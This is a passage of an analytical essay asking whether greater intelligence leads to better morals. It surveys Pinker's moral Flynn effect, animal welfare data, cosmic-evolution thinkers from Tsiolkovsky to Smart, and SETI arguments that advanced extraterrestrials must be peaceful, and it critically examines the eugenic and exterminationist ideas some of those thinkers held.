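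On 20 January 1942, fifteen officials met in a villa at Wannsee, near Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law. The minutes refer to "evacuation" to the east, but Adolf Eichmann, who prepared them, later testified that the participants had talked openly about killing and that he had put their words into official language. Whatever they believed about right and wrong, they could predict how others would judge what they were doing.

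These men disprove the claim that high human intelligence guarantees good conduct. They don't show that intelligent people are more likely to commit atrocities, because governments of every kind tend to promote able people. A fair comparison would need the scores of equally senior officials who refused to take part. But the men's intelligence probably increased the number of people killed, because deporting millions across a continent at war required timetables, legal definitions and agreements between ministries.

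### Pinker's "moral Flynn effect"

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the long run and that better reasoning is one of the causes. He also credits strong states, trade, the growing influence of women, and wider contact with other people's lives. His argument about reasoning starts with the Flynn effect, named after the political scientist James Flynn, who showed that average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade during much of the twentieth century. It runs as follows:

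1. Scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning, such as finding what two things have in common.
2. Abstract reasoning helps people to step outside their own point of view and see that they have no special claim to good treatment.
3. People who see this are less willing to harm others.
4. The rise in abstract reasoning therefore helped to reduce violence, in what Pinker calls a "moral Flynn effect."

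Flynn told a story that illustrates the second step. As young men, he and his brother asked their father, who held the racial prejudices of his day, how he would feel if he woke up one morning and had turned black. Their father replied that it was the stupidest thing they had ever said, and asked if they knew anyone who had ever woken up black. He never considered the question, so he never had to accept or reject the moral conclusion. People used to hypothetical questions are more likely to consider it, though they may still not act on the answer.

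The timing fits Pinker's argument poorly. By his own account, murder in England fell more than tenfold between the Middle Ages and the start of the twentieth century, before anyone measured a rise in scores. Europe also abolished legal torture and most of its slavery in that period. Scores then rose through two world wars and while the American murder rate doubled between the early 1960s and 1980. The scores of Norwegian conscripts have fallen since the cohorts born in the mid-1970s, without a corresponding rise in murder. Rising intelligence could still have had a small effect hidden by larger forces, such as policing or the number of young men in the population. But Flynn doubted that the gains were a general rise in intelligence, because that would mean the average person in 1900 was mentally disabled by modern standards.

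Critics also dispute whether war has declined. Pinker estimated that war caused about 15 percent of deaths in prehistoric societies and about 3 percent in the twentieth century. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's list of prehistoric sites is weighted towards unusually violent ones. Pinker's evidence for a recent decline includes the absence of war between great powers since the 1950s. But very large wars are rare and vary enormously in size, so a long peace may be luck. If such wars broke out at random about once a century, there would be a 45 percent chance of going 80 years without one (e⁻⁰·⁸ ≈ 0.45). Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, calculated in 2018 that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

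Clauset's result does not show that the danger of war is unchanged, and there are reasons to think it has fallen. One is nuclear weapons, which deter war through fear and require no moral improvement. Buckle drew a similar conclusion about war from less than forty years of peace. The long decline in murder is much better established than any decline in war, and courts, police and trade explain a large part of it. Pinker's argument about reasoning therefore plausibly explains how people gain moral knowledge, but it is more doubtful as an explanation of why they became less violent.

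### How humans treat animals

More intelligent people still depend on less intelligent people in many ways. Humans depend far less on the goodwill of animals, which cannot vote, bargain or organize a revolt. How humans treat animals is therefore one of the few available tests of the fourth step in which the difference in intelligence is very large.

So far, the results mostly count against the belief. Humans now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. During the twentieth century, while test scores rose and schooling spread, farmers in the richest countries moved most of their hens and pigs into cages and crowded sheds. They relied on scientific advances, including vitamins that let chickens grow without sunlight and drugs that controlled disease in crowded buildings.

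Concern for animals has also grown. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012. There is some evidence that intelligence plays a part. Catharine Gale and colleagues reported in 2007 that, in a British study of 8,170 people, those who were vegetarians at 30 had scored about five points higher than the rest on an IQ test at age ten. But fewer than one in twenty called themselves vegetarian, and a third of those ate fish or chicken. Some may also have avoided meat for their health.

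The ethicists provide a sharper test because many of them think that eating meat is wrong. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 60 percent of the ethicists surveyed rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of other professors. But when he and Rust asked the professors whether they had eaten meat at their last evening meal, the groups showed no statistically significant difference. Many of these professors apparently reached moral knowledge, or at least a moral opinion, without acting on it.

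Teaching ethics can have some effect on behavior. In an experiment published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and the philosopher Peter Singer assigned more than a thousand students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or charity. Afterwards, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had discussed meat, and did not change among those who had discussed charity. The drop shows a change in what some students bought, at least for a few weeks, though most went on buying meat.

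Humans have long understood that animals suffer, and Jeremy Bentham argued for protecting them in 1789. Most people who eat meat today could live well without it, and they eat it mainly because of taste, habit and price. A defender of the belief could say that humans evolved to eat meat and are still only moderately intelligent, and that a wiser species would have stopped. The defender may be right, but a more intelligent being could also have tastes and habits that harmed others.

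## Cosmic evolution toward benevolent minds

Spencer expected social life to improve people on Earth, though a long war could undo this. Other writers extended moral improvement to the whole universe. In their view, called cosmic-evolution futurism, the universe develops toward more mind, that mind will be good, and humanity is one stage on the way. A disaster on one planet matters little, because the development will continue on other planets or in later ages. But something has to make the later minds good as well as clever, and the view's defenders have proposed quite different causes.

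The hope that the universe protects what is good is older than any theory of evolution. Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, describes how people before the Enlightenment assumed a moral cosmos in which whatever can exist does exist somewhere, so that no species could be lost permanently. Geology, the study of populations and the mathematics of probability made human extinction conceivable. Philosophers also began to separate facts from values, which suggested that if rational beings died out, nothing else would preserve what they valued. Some later writers accepted this, while others used evolution and astronomy to argue again for a moral cosmos.

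### Tsiolkovsky's painless extinction

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial Russian schoolteacher, worked out the mathematics of space travel by rocket in 1903. He also published 68 philosophical works (Siddiqi, 2016, *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*). He believed that all matter consists of indestructible atoms that can feel. In his view, when a person dies, the atoms scatter, notice nothing for perhaps billions of years, and eventually become part of another living thing. Since an atom may end up anywhere, he held that its fate depends on the state of the whole universe.

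Shortly before his death, Tsiolkovsky (1935), in *The Cosmic Philosophy*, argued roughly as follows:

1. The universe contains an immense number of planets with intelligent life, and many are billions of years older than Earth.
2. Reason, given enough time, leads to what is good, so the oldest beings are the best as well as the most powerful.
3. They know how much their own ancestors suffered, and want to spare other planets the same pain.
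4. They can travel between the stars and multiply as fast as they like.
5. They therefore replace imperfect life with their own kind wherever they find it, and almost no suffering is left in the universe.

When these beings visit a planet with primitive animals, they destroy the animals "as much as possible without suffering." Tsiolkovsky asks whether this is cruel and answers that the animals would otherwise go on killing one another in agony for millions of years, whereas the visitors end all suffering within a few years or even days. Two years earlier, *Citizens of the Universe* (Tsiolkovsky, 1933) had proposed the slower method of stopping imperfect creatures from reproducing.

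Tsiolkovsky's beings pass the first three of the four steps, since they have moral beliefs, care about them and act on them. They fail the fourth for anyone they judge imperfect, whom they kill out of compassion. More compassion would therefore not save their victims, though it might have stopped T. H. Huxley's administrator, who weeded out colonists to make a colony succeed.

Better knowledge might undermine Tsiolkovsky's case for elimination. He thought that elimination harms nobody, because the atoms of an animal or an imperfect human can come back to life only in a perfect creature, or in a plant or similar organism that feels no pain. There is no good evidence for this. If it is false, an antelope that dies painlessly loses the rest of its life, and a well-informed visitor would know that. But elimination can also be defended without the theory of atoms. Suppose that only the total balance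 of happiness over suffering matters, that the antelopes on a planet suffer more than they enjoy, and that their replacements would be happy. Replacing them then raises the total. People who find this monstrous are rejecting the moral premise that only the total matters, and it isn't obvious that a greater intellect would agree with them.

The visitors also have to decide who counts as imperfect. Siddiqi quotes an essay, finished in 1918, in which Tsiolkovsky wrote that he did not want to live the life of "the lowest races." He concluded that the good of every atom, "even the atom of a Papuan," required those races to die out. By his reasoning, this would benefit the Papuans themselves. Siddiqi connects the passage with the racist and eugenic ideas of the time.

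Few people read Tsiolkovsky's philosophy while he lived. Siddiqi finds no evidence that the engineers behind the Soviet space programme drew on it, and notes that the label "Russian Cosmism" dates from about 1970. Tsiolkovsky matters here because he held the belief in one of its strongest forms and accepted its consequence for weaker beings.

### Haldane and Russell on what science does to morals

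In Britain, several scientists and writers imagined equally distant futures without assuming that the minds in them would be good. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who had fought in the First World War, read a paper on the subject to a Cambridge discussion society in February 1923. In the published version, *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1924), Haldane does expect science to produce moral progress, but through fear and discomfort. He argues that applied science magnifies injustices until people can no longer bear them, and that ordinary people whom "all the prophets and poets could not move" then end them.

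Haldane's main example was war. Idealists had called for a united world for centuries, and nobody listened. He credited the League of Nations to men like the chemists Black and Kekulé and the aviation pioneer Langley, whose work had helped make war unbearable. He thought it might take "another world-war or two" to convert the majority to a world state. If such a war wrecked civilization, humanity would probably have to wait a couple of thousand years for another chance, a delay he called negligible to a student of geology.

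After the Second World War, governments set up the United Nations but not a world state. Fear of nuclear weapons has probably restrained the great powers since then, which partly fits Haldane's account. But the mechanism works only when the harm reaches people who can stop it. Haldane was hopeful because he expected that in the next war "no one will be behind the front line," so even the fiercest nationalists would suffer. The suffering of caged hens, by contrast, can grow for decades without becoming intolerable to anyone who could end it.

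Haldane also thought that greater power changes which actions are right. In his examples, resignation to an epidemic was a religious virtue until people understood hygiene, when it became an offence, and patriotism was admirable until armaments improved. The New Atlantis' *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* objects that if each age fits its morals to its technology, nobody can say that the later morals are better, and might makes right. The objection is partly fair, since Haldane did describe all beliefs and values as unsafe. Yet his epidemic example assumes a constant concern for human life, with new knowledge changing only what that concern requires. He called the prospect hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers."

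The philosopher Bertrand Russell was less hopeful still. In *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), he replied that science helps people in power carry out their purposes more fully, which is good only if the purposes are good, and he thought that in his day they were mostly evil. Dogs overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger to survive, and Russell thought that humans similarly had more rivalry in them than an industrial world could stand. He compared business magnates to football teams. Two teams could score far more goals by cooperating, but they want to win, and magnates likewise want victory more than money.

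Russell accepted much of Condorcet's view of self-interest. He thought that what benefits one person in the long run usually benefits others, so perfectly rational people could make the world "almost a paradise" through intelligence alone. But people who feel an impulse to hurt someone persuade themselves that doing so is in their interest. Russell gave the example of early Quaker shopkeepers, who refused to haggle because they considered it lying to ask for more than they would accept. Customers liked the fixed prices, and the Quakers grew rich. A cunning shopkeeper could have discovered the same thing, but according to Russell nobody was cunning enough. Russell admitted that he had forgotten where he read this, so it is only an illustration. It suggests that kindness may serve people's own interest more reliably than calculation does.

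Russell then imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with a substance that fills them with benevolence. Unless the physiologists were already benevolent, he argued, they would instead win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. He concluded that only kindliness can save the world, and that people who knew how to produce it would not do so unless they were already kind.

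Russell overstated the difficulty, because kindness comes in degrees. Someone who is a little kind may wish to be kinder, and many parents try to raise children with better tempers than their own. Even a selfish ruler might want his subjects to be gentle. Still, Russell was right that learning how to make minds benevolent does not give anyone a reason to do it.

### Bernal's human zoo and Stapledon's Star Maker

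The physicist J. D. Bernal took up both essays in 1929. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, he imagined people replacing most of their bodies with machinery, linking their minds together and moving into space. He thought this, or something like it, had about an even chance of happening. Only scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would change. The rest would live in peace and plenty, kept docile by psychological methods "under the appearance of perfect freedom."

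Bernal considered two outcomes for the unaltered majority. If there was not room for both kinds, the better organized would have to reduce the others' numbers "in self-defense." If the altered people had already left for space, they might keep the Earth as a "human zoo," which he thought should please both sides. The zoo would be so well managed that its inhabitants would not realize they were there for observation and experiment.

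Bernal also saw reasons why humanity might stay together. Science needed talented recruits and many assistants from the general population, and scientists felt the same loyalties as everyone else. But he expected these ties to weaken, and warned that scientists' curiosity "may be stronger than their humanity." This matters because Spencer and Condorcet both relied on people needing one another, while Bernal's altered humans would need the people in the zoo only as subjects to study.

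Bernal did not claim to know what the altered minds would feel, but he thought they would probably control their emotions, choosing whichever feeling helped with the task at hand. Sympathy would then last only as long as they had a use for it or chose to keep it. He did not expect wisdom to reduce the danger of their destroying themselves, because as they learned more they would want more and take greater risks.

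Moynihan (2020), in *Can Intelligence Escape its Terrestrial Past*, traces this way of thinking from Haldane's generation to the present. In this tradition, intelligent beings try to escape their evolutionary past by replacing what chance has produced with what they design, and the artificial world they build brings its own dangers. They may or may not achieve a good future.

The British novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon turned these ideas into fiction. His *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over about two billion years, and The New Atlantis notes that most of them destroy themselves, some by misusing their scientific powers. The Fifth Men, among the wisest and most sensitive of the eighteen, exterminate the intelligent sea creatures of Venus because they need the planet, though doing so greatly distresses them.

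*Star Maker* (Stapledon, 1937), written while fascism was spreading in Europe, follows a traveller whose mind joins with others to explore the cosmos. Some worlds reach a high level of shared wisdom, but the chapter *Intimations of the Star Maker* opens with a warning that triumph is not the normal fate of intelligent races, and mentions thousands of worlds that met disaster. When the travellers glimpse the creator, he is studying his finished work with critical affection. In the chapter *Mature Creating*, he loves his creatures "without pity." He has outgrown any wish to rescue them, because he thinks that their particular worth lies in their limits and that saving them from those limits would annihilate them.

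Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings eliminate lower creatures out of pity, while Stapledon's creator feels no pity and leaves them to suffer. Both could sincerely call themselves loving. Stapledon's novel makes it easy to imagine a supreme intellect whose love would not help us, though a novel is not evidence about real minds.

### Teilhard de Chardin and the Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest who studied fossils, gave love a much larger role. He wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* mostly in the late 1930s, but his superiors in the Church refused to let him publish it, and it came out in 1955, a few months after he died. Its main argument runs roughly as follows:

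1. Over time, matter arranges itself into more complex forms, from atoms to cells to brains, and consciousness grows with complexity.
2. Humans have spread over the whole surface of a round planet. As their numbers grow they press against one another, and their minds join in a layer of thought around the Earth, which he called the noosphere.
3. Force can pack people together, but only love can unite them while leaving each of them a person.
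4. Nobody can love an abstraction or a crowd, so the point on which minds converge must itself be personal, and must already exist.

He called this point Omega and identified it with the Christian God. Goodness therefore comes from the attraction of Omega, and intelligence matters because it lets beings feel that attraction.

The third step does not follow from the second. Crowding brings people into contact, but neighbours who compete for the same land may come to hate each other. Teilhard knew this. He had carried stretchers through the First World War, and he described totalitarian states as anthills that had replaced brotherhood. He inferred that humanity needs love to unite without crushing people, which is plausible, but it doesn't follow that humanity will develop that love.

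The biologist Peter Medawar, who had just won a Nobel Prize, reviewed the English translation in the journal *Mind* in 1961. He called most of the book nonsense, and wrote that Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because "before deceiving others he has taken great pains to deceive himself." Medawar objected that Teilhard had asked people to read the book purely as a scientific treatise but used scientific words such as "energy" for things that nobody could measure. Teilhard wrote of a "radial" energy that draws matter toward greater complexity and consciousness. Medawar suggested that the only sensible meaning of this term was something like information. A fertilized human egg, for example, contains more complicated instructions than a bacterium. But he thought it silly to treat the amount of information as a measure of consciousness, and information has even less to do with love.

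Theodosius Dobzhansky, a leading geneticist of the twentieth century and a Christian, defended Teilhard in *The Biology of Ultimate Concern* (1967). He conceded that Teilhard's book was not simply science, but read it as an attempt to combine science, metaphysics and religious faith into one picture of the world, and thought the attempt deserved respect. He also pointed out that Teilhard described evolution as "groping," trying everything and often failing, which is compatible with natural selection.

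Dobzhansky's reply clears Teilhard of the charge of fraud, but it also weakens his argument. If the Omega Point is a matter of faith, fossils and brain sizes do not support it, and people without that faith have no reason to expect minds to converge in love.

### Julian Huxley's evolutionary humanism

The biologist Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson and the first director-general of UNESCO, wrote an admiring introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*. He shared Teilhard's vision of a universe becoming conscious of itself through humanity, but could not accept his views on the supernatural.

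In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), Julian Huxley defined biological progress as a rise in the upper limit of organisms' control over their environment and independence from it. Most species do not progress in this sense, and he thought only humans still could. He denied that evolution had any goal, writing that "purposes in life are made, not found." In 1943, fifty years after his grandfather had set ethics against the cosmic process, he argued that the conflict largely disappears once evolution works through ideas and institutions, because people can then choose its direction. He called his outlook evolutionary humanism.

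On this account, human choice informed by science produces goodness. This is more believable than Omega, but it leaves open whether greater intelligence brings moral improvement. People can gain control over their environment without becoming kinder, as modern chicken sheds show. As Moore said of Spencer, calling conduct more evolved does not show that it is better. And if people must choose the direction, the future will be good only if they choose well, and the belief about intelligence was supposed to explain why they would. Huxley's own choices were mixed. He attacked Nazi race theory in the 1930s, but he remained a eugenicist and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959.

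### Smart's ethical networks

In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), the American futurist John Smart attributes moral progress to networks rather than to God or human choice. He starts from the growth of an embryo, which reliably produces a body with a heart and two eyes even though many details of the process are random. Smart suspects that the universe develops in a similar way, so that intelligent civilizations everywhere pass through predictable stages. He argues that life advances the success of networks more than that of individuals or groups. He believes that ethics and empathy hold the most advanced networks together and grow stronger as those networks become more complex. He expects machine-based life to be more ethical than biological life could ever be.

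Smart's evidence is mainly the historical decline in violence that Pinker describes, and he admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs." When a reader asked what he meant by a network, Smart pointed to life as a whole, in which bacteria exchange genes and viruses have left traces in our DNA. That network has lasted for billions of years, but it includes tapeworms and malaria, and most of its members die young.

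His comparison with the embryo raises another problem, because an embryo develops partly through the death of its own cells. Fingers, for example, separate because the cells between them die on schedule, which benefits the body. If a civilization develops as an embryo does, its health may require the deaths of some of its members, or of less advanced beings that stand in its way. Smart also observes that mature organisms are more stable and predictable than young ones, but these traits do not show that a civilization is benevolent, since a prison camp can have both.

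It is still plausible that large networks need some ethics, but these ethics mostly protect the people whose cooperation the network needs, as with the colonial settlers of Spencer's day. Eighteenth-century Britain had banks, insurers, newspapers and worldwide trade, and it used them to ship more than two million Africans into slavery. Campaigners later used the same connections to help end the slave trade, through newspapers, petitions and a boycott of sugar.

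### What could count against a cosmic direction

Each of these writers had a way to reconcile his theory with suffering or moral decline. Tsiolkovsky believed that advanced beings abolish suffering, but that they leave a few promising planets alone, including Earth, to produce fresh stock because even perfect planets can decline. Any suffering we observe will therefore be on one of the exceptions. Teilhard thought that evil might fade away as minds converged, but also that it might grow alongside good and peak at the end, so neither outcome could refute him. Smart's critic pointed out that western Europe took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart answered that the moral arc has more humps than Pinker showed, but he didn't say how long a hump may last.

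Tsiolkovsky did make a prediction that astronomers can check. He expected advanced populations to live all around their suns and use all of the sunlight. They would have to give off the used energy as heat, which would make their galaxies glow in the infrared. In 2015 the astronomer Roger Griffith and his colleagues reported on a search of about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which anyone seemed to be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into waste heat. This counts against a universe full of the beings Tsiolkovsky described. It is consistent with Smart's view that advanced minds shrink into ever smaller and denser spaces and finally into something like black holes, but it is also consistent with there being no such minds.

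People who think evolution has a direction usually cite the history of life on Earth, which began with microbes and has led to us. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1996 that this would happen without any drive toward complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it had no room to become simpler, and random change would gradually produce some more complex creatures while most living things remained bacteria, as they have. Also, anyone who asks whether evolution has a direction must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can infer little from our own history about what usually happens.

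A fair test of Smart's claim would need separate measures of how complex a civilization is and how it treats beings that have no power over it, as well as a time limit set in advance. The results on Earth are mixed so far, and Earth is only one case, so a second civilization would provide far better evidence. If astronomers found one that had lasted a million years and still shared its planet with flourishing, less intelligent species, Smart's view would look much stronger. If it had painlessly replaced them all, that would support Tsiolkovsky's view of what advanced beings do, and our safety could depend on the exceptions he expected them to make.

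## The argument that advanced extraterrestrials must be peaceful

Nobody has found an extraterrestrial civilization, so people who write about the morals of extraterrestrials have to reason from what they know about humans. Kant did so in *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), where he argued that minds become more perfect with distance from the Sun. He traced both error and vice to coarse, sluggish matter in the brain, which makes thinking tiring, so people settle for hasty opinions and give in to their passions. Far from the Sun, he reasoned, there is so little heat that only lighter and finer matter could stay active. The inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn must be made of such matter, so they must think faster and more clearly than we do, and would regard Newton much as we regard an ape. Kant found support for this in Jupiter's ten-hour day, which would hardly give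 a human time to sleep.

Kant expected "beautiful results" for the morals of the more intelligent beings on the outer planets, because he believed that clear insights attract a mind more strongly than bodily pleasures do. He was more cautious about whether the inhabitants of other planets ever sin. Sin seemed to him to require a position somewhere between wisdom and irrationality. The inhabitants of the outer planets may be "too refined and too wise" for it, and those of the inner planets too dull to be responsible for what they do. Only Earth, and perhaps Mars, would then lie in the dangerous middle. Kant left the question to people more willing to speculate about what nobody can prove.

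If Kant was right about beings of middling intelligence, greater intelligence makes wrongdoing possible before it prevents it, and a species could spend a long time between those two stages. Kant, like Malthus after him, blamed the body for much wrongdoing. Neither argument rules out a mind that has no bodily temptations but still cares about nobody else.

H. G. Wells imagined beings of this kind in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). His Martians are little more than huge heads with tentacles. They have no sex, never sleep, and inject themselves with blood from living people instead of eating. The narrator suspects that they descend from creatures like us, and says that a brain without a body would become "a mere selfish intelligence." Their planet is older than ours and is growing too cold to live on, and this threat has "brightened their intellects, enlarged their powers, and hardened their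 hearts." When the first cylinder lands, the narrator is writing a paper on how moral ideas will develop as civilization advances. After the invasion he finds it on his desk, unfinished, with the last sentence stopping partway through a prediction.

Kant thought the body hindered virtue, while Wells's narrator thinks the body supplies the feelings that virtue needs. Neither Kant nor Wells had evidence about life on other planets, but Wells had a human precedent for intelligent invaders without mercy. His narrator asks readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, because European settlers had waged a war of extermination against the Tasmanians, who still have living descendants.

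### The argument from survival

Nuclear weapons gave astronomers a new reason to expect peaceful extraterrestrials. In 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake made the first search for radio signals from other civilizations, which began the field now called the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). A year later he proposed an equation for the number of civilizations we might detect in our galaxy, and its last term is how long those civilizations survive.

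The astronomers Carl Sagan and Iosif Shklovskii described two extremes in a passage quoted in daviddarling.info's *hazards to extraterrestrial civilizations*. A civilization may destroy itself within a century of becoming able to communicate between the stars, or it may learn "to live with itself" and then last more than a hundred million years.

In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1978), Sagan reasoned that any message we received would probably come from a civilization far ahead of us, since one only slightly behind us would have no radio telescopes. A single message would show "that it is possible to live through technological adolescence," because the senders had done it. This claim is modest, and we could not infer from it how the senders treat others.

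In *Cosmos* (1980), Sagan called it pointless to worry about the intentions of an advanced civilization, because its long survival probably meant that its members had "learned to live with themselves and others" (quoted on the website Quotewise). Drake expected generosity as well. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (2024), the historian of science Rebecca Charbonneau quotes his prediction from 1992: "I fully expect an alien civilization to bequeath us vast libraries of useful information." In the 1970s, Drake had suggested that beings who had learned to live indefinitely would be too afraid of dying to risk a war, and would rather share their secret with younger civilizations.

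The argument from survival can be set out as follows:

1. Technology eventually gives a civilization the power to destroy itself.
2. Aggressive civilizations with this power usually do destroy themselves.
3. Civilizations that survive long after gaining it are therefore mostly unaggressive.
4. Any civilization that contacts us has probably survived for a long time.
5. It will therefore probably be peaceful toward us.

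The first three steps describe selection. Most old mushroom hunters are careful, because careless ones are more likely to have died of poisoning, but this doesn't mean that hunting mushrooms made anyone careful. Similarly, intelligence could supply the weapons that destroy aggressive civilizations without making any civilization kinder. Unlike Kant's argument, this one does not depend on moral knowledge or motivation.

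Sagan relied on intelligence as well as selection. In a passage from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), quoted on the web page *fermi paradox*, he imagined civilizations that realize how dangerous science can be and "place limits on what may and what must not be done." Others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. The prudent civilizations use their intelligence to restrain themselves, but they could do this entirely for their own sake, as Condorcet expected people to do once they understood their interests.

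### A worked example

Some invented figures show how selection could work. Suppose 1,000 civilizations have just acquired weapons that could destroy them, and 100 are restrained enough not to use those weapons. If 60 percent of the restrained civilizations and 10 percent of the others survive the dangerous period that follows, 60 restrained civilizations and 90 others remain. The restrained share has risen from 10 percent to 40 percent.

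If half of the restrained civilizations are also kind to outsiders, none of the others are, and this kindness does not affect survival, then 30 of the 150 survivors, or 20 percent, are kind to outsiders. Selection has quadrupled their share, but a survivor met at random would still have a four in five chance of not being kind to outsiders.

Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, expect selection to go much further. They note that Earth-like planets are typically about two billion years older than Earth, so civilizations there have probably faced more dangers. They compare these dangers to a sieve and argue that almost all the surviving civilizations will eventually be morally superior to ours, meaning that their members reason well about morality and consistently act on their conclusions.

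An unrestrained civilization might also survive by luck. Ćirković and Katić answer that among many civilizations, as in the profits of a casino, the effects of luck "average out to zero." This is a mistake for a single dangerous period. A casino can predict its total profit, but some gamblers still go home richer. Similarly, 90 unrestrained civilizations survive in the example. Ćirković and Katić's answer works better if the dangers keep returning, and the table shows what happens if the survivors face the same odds again.

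| Dangerous periods survived | Civilizations left | Restrained | Kind to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 150 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 45 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | about 22 | 96% | 48% |

After three periods, nearly all the survivors are restrained. But the share that are kind to outsiders can never exceed half, however many periods follow, because such kindness doesn't help a civilization survive these dangers. To infer kindness from restraint, Ćirković and Katić have to assume that whatever makes a civilization restrained also makes it moral in general. That may be true if the restraint comes from sympathy, but restraint could also come from fear or strict policing.

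The table also suggests that selection works best if danger lasts a long time. Sagan and Shklovskii thought that a civilization that survived its first century would probably be safe from itself. If so, there might be only one dangerous period, and many of the survivors could have been lucky. *Speculations on the First Contact*, another work on SETI, claims that every civilization that has passed through its technological adolescence must have developed ethically. But in the example, 4 percent of the survivors are exceptions even after three dangerous periods.

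Selection on this scale also requires many civilizations to be destroyed. In a passage quoted by Big Think, Sagan himself considered the possibility that only a "pitiful few" technological civilizations escape destruction. The argument also gives no reason to expect a civilization that has just acquired the dangerous technology to be peaceful. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for less than a century, so it belongs near the top of the table.

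### Peace at home and hostility abroad

The science writer Keith Cooper objects to the survival argument in a conversation with Paul Gilster on Gilster's website, Centauri Dreams. He points out that a species could live at peace with itself and still be hostile to life on other planets. Wells's Martians fit this description, since they prepare their invasion in almost perfect unanimity. Cooper adds that a dictatorship could keep the peace on a planet where nobody is free.

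During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, partly because each could have destroyed the other. But the United States fought in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, in wars that killed millions of people. Both governments showed much more restraint toward an enemy that could destroy them than toward people who could not. An advanced civilization that had learned restraint to avoid destroying itself would probably have little to fear from us, so it would not have the same reason to spare us.

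War can also end because one side wins. China's Warring States period ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin conquered its last rival. The Qin dynasty fell within fifteen years, so a defender of Sagan could argue that harsh empires don't last. But Qin had no electronic surveillance or automated weapons, and a conqueror with much better technology might keep power far longer. If a long-lived civilization sent us a radio message, we could not tell from the civilization's age whether its people had outgrown aggression or its most aggressive faction had won.

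In their book *Imagined Life*, which Gilster quotes, James Trefil and Michael Summers doubt that evolution produces gentle species. They tell the joke about two hikers who meet a hungry bear. One drops his backpack, explaining that he only needs to outrun his friend. They conclude that advanced extraterrestrials will probably be no more moral or less warlike than we are. Cooper replies that a harsh planet might instead favour creatures that work together, and that minds that are no longer biological might not keep the habits they evolved. Cooper's first point resembles Kropotkin's reply to Huxley, and here too the cooperation may not extend to outsiders.

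A defender of the survival argument could say that attacking strangers is also dangerous, because they might have stronger allies. That risk might discourage conquest, but it might equally encourage a civilization to destroy possible rivals before they become strong. The civilization would not be acting out of concern for others in either case.

Radio contact is a special case because we would hear only from civilizations that chose to transmit. If sending powerful signals for centuries takes a great deal of resources and brings no return, the senders may be unusually generous. Cooper thinks signals are therefore unlikely, because most animals that help others help their relatives or expect something back, and a civilization hundreds of light-years away is not related to us and might wait centuries for a reply. He adds that some senders might want to convert us to their religion. Sagan was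 more hopeful. He pointed out that humans bury time capsules and write books for people they will never meet, and suggested that a civilization that had once benefited from such a message might want to help others in turn. He also thought a more advanced civilization could easily supply the power.

### Hawking's warning and the charge of projection

In a 2010 television series, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned against trying to contact extraterrestrials. He suggested they might have used up their own planet's resources and be looking for others to conquer, and he compared their arrival to Columbus's, which turned out badly for Native Americans. A defender of Sagan could reply that fifteenth-century Spain had no weapons that could destroy it, so it had never passed the test that is supposed to remove aggressive civilizations. The wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan are harder to explain this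 way, because countries with nuclear weapons fought them.

Other replies do not depend on extraterrestrials being kind. Sagan pointed out that we could ignore a radio message and its senders would never know we had received it. Ćirković and Katić argue that a sufficiently advanced civilization could detect us whether or not we send messages. This weakens the case for keeping silent but gives no reason to expect kind treatment.

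Sagan suggested in *Cosmos* that our fear of extraterrestrials might be a projection of our guilt about what we had done to less advanced societies. Charbonneau extends this charge to the whole field, arguing that SETI scientists' hopes, as well as their fears, projected their worries about the Cold War onto the universe. Philip Morrison, a leading SETI scientist who had worked on the atomic bomb and seen the devastation in Japan, called SETI the "archaeology of the future." At a joint American and Soviet conference in 1971, the astronomer James Elliot proposed that the two countries signal other civilizations by exploding their combined nuclear arsenals far from Earth, which would also have disarmed both countries at once.

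According to an essay in Cato Unbound, Sagan generalized from humanity's nuclear danger to every other species, and his moral and political motives were clear. The essay adds that the idea helped him explain why we hear nothing, since civilizations that destroy themselves send no messages. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, observe that many discussions of contact assume a scenario drawn from the author's own hopes and fears.

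More recent speculation seems to reflect newer worries. In *Where are all the aliens?*, the journalist Leonard David reports a 2026 proposal by Erik Geslin, who suspects that civilizations capable of interstellar travel have moved beyond conquest and ecological destruction. He suggests they may be avoiding us out of prudence, because they can see how we treat our planet and one another. Sagan would have taken a message as a hopeful sign, and Geslin attributes the lack of messages to the same kind of moral maturity, so it is hard to see what radio astronomers could find that would count against the idea that advanced civilizations are peaceful.

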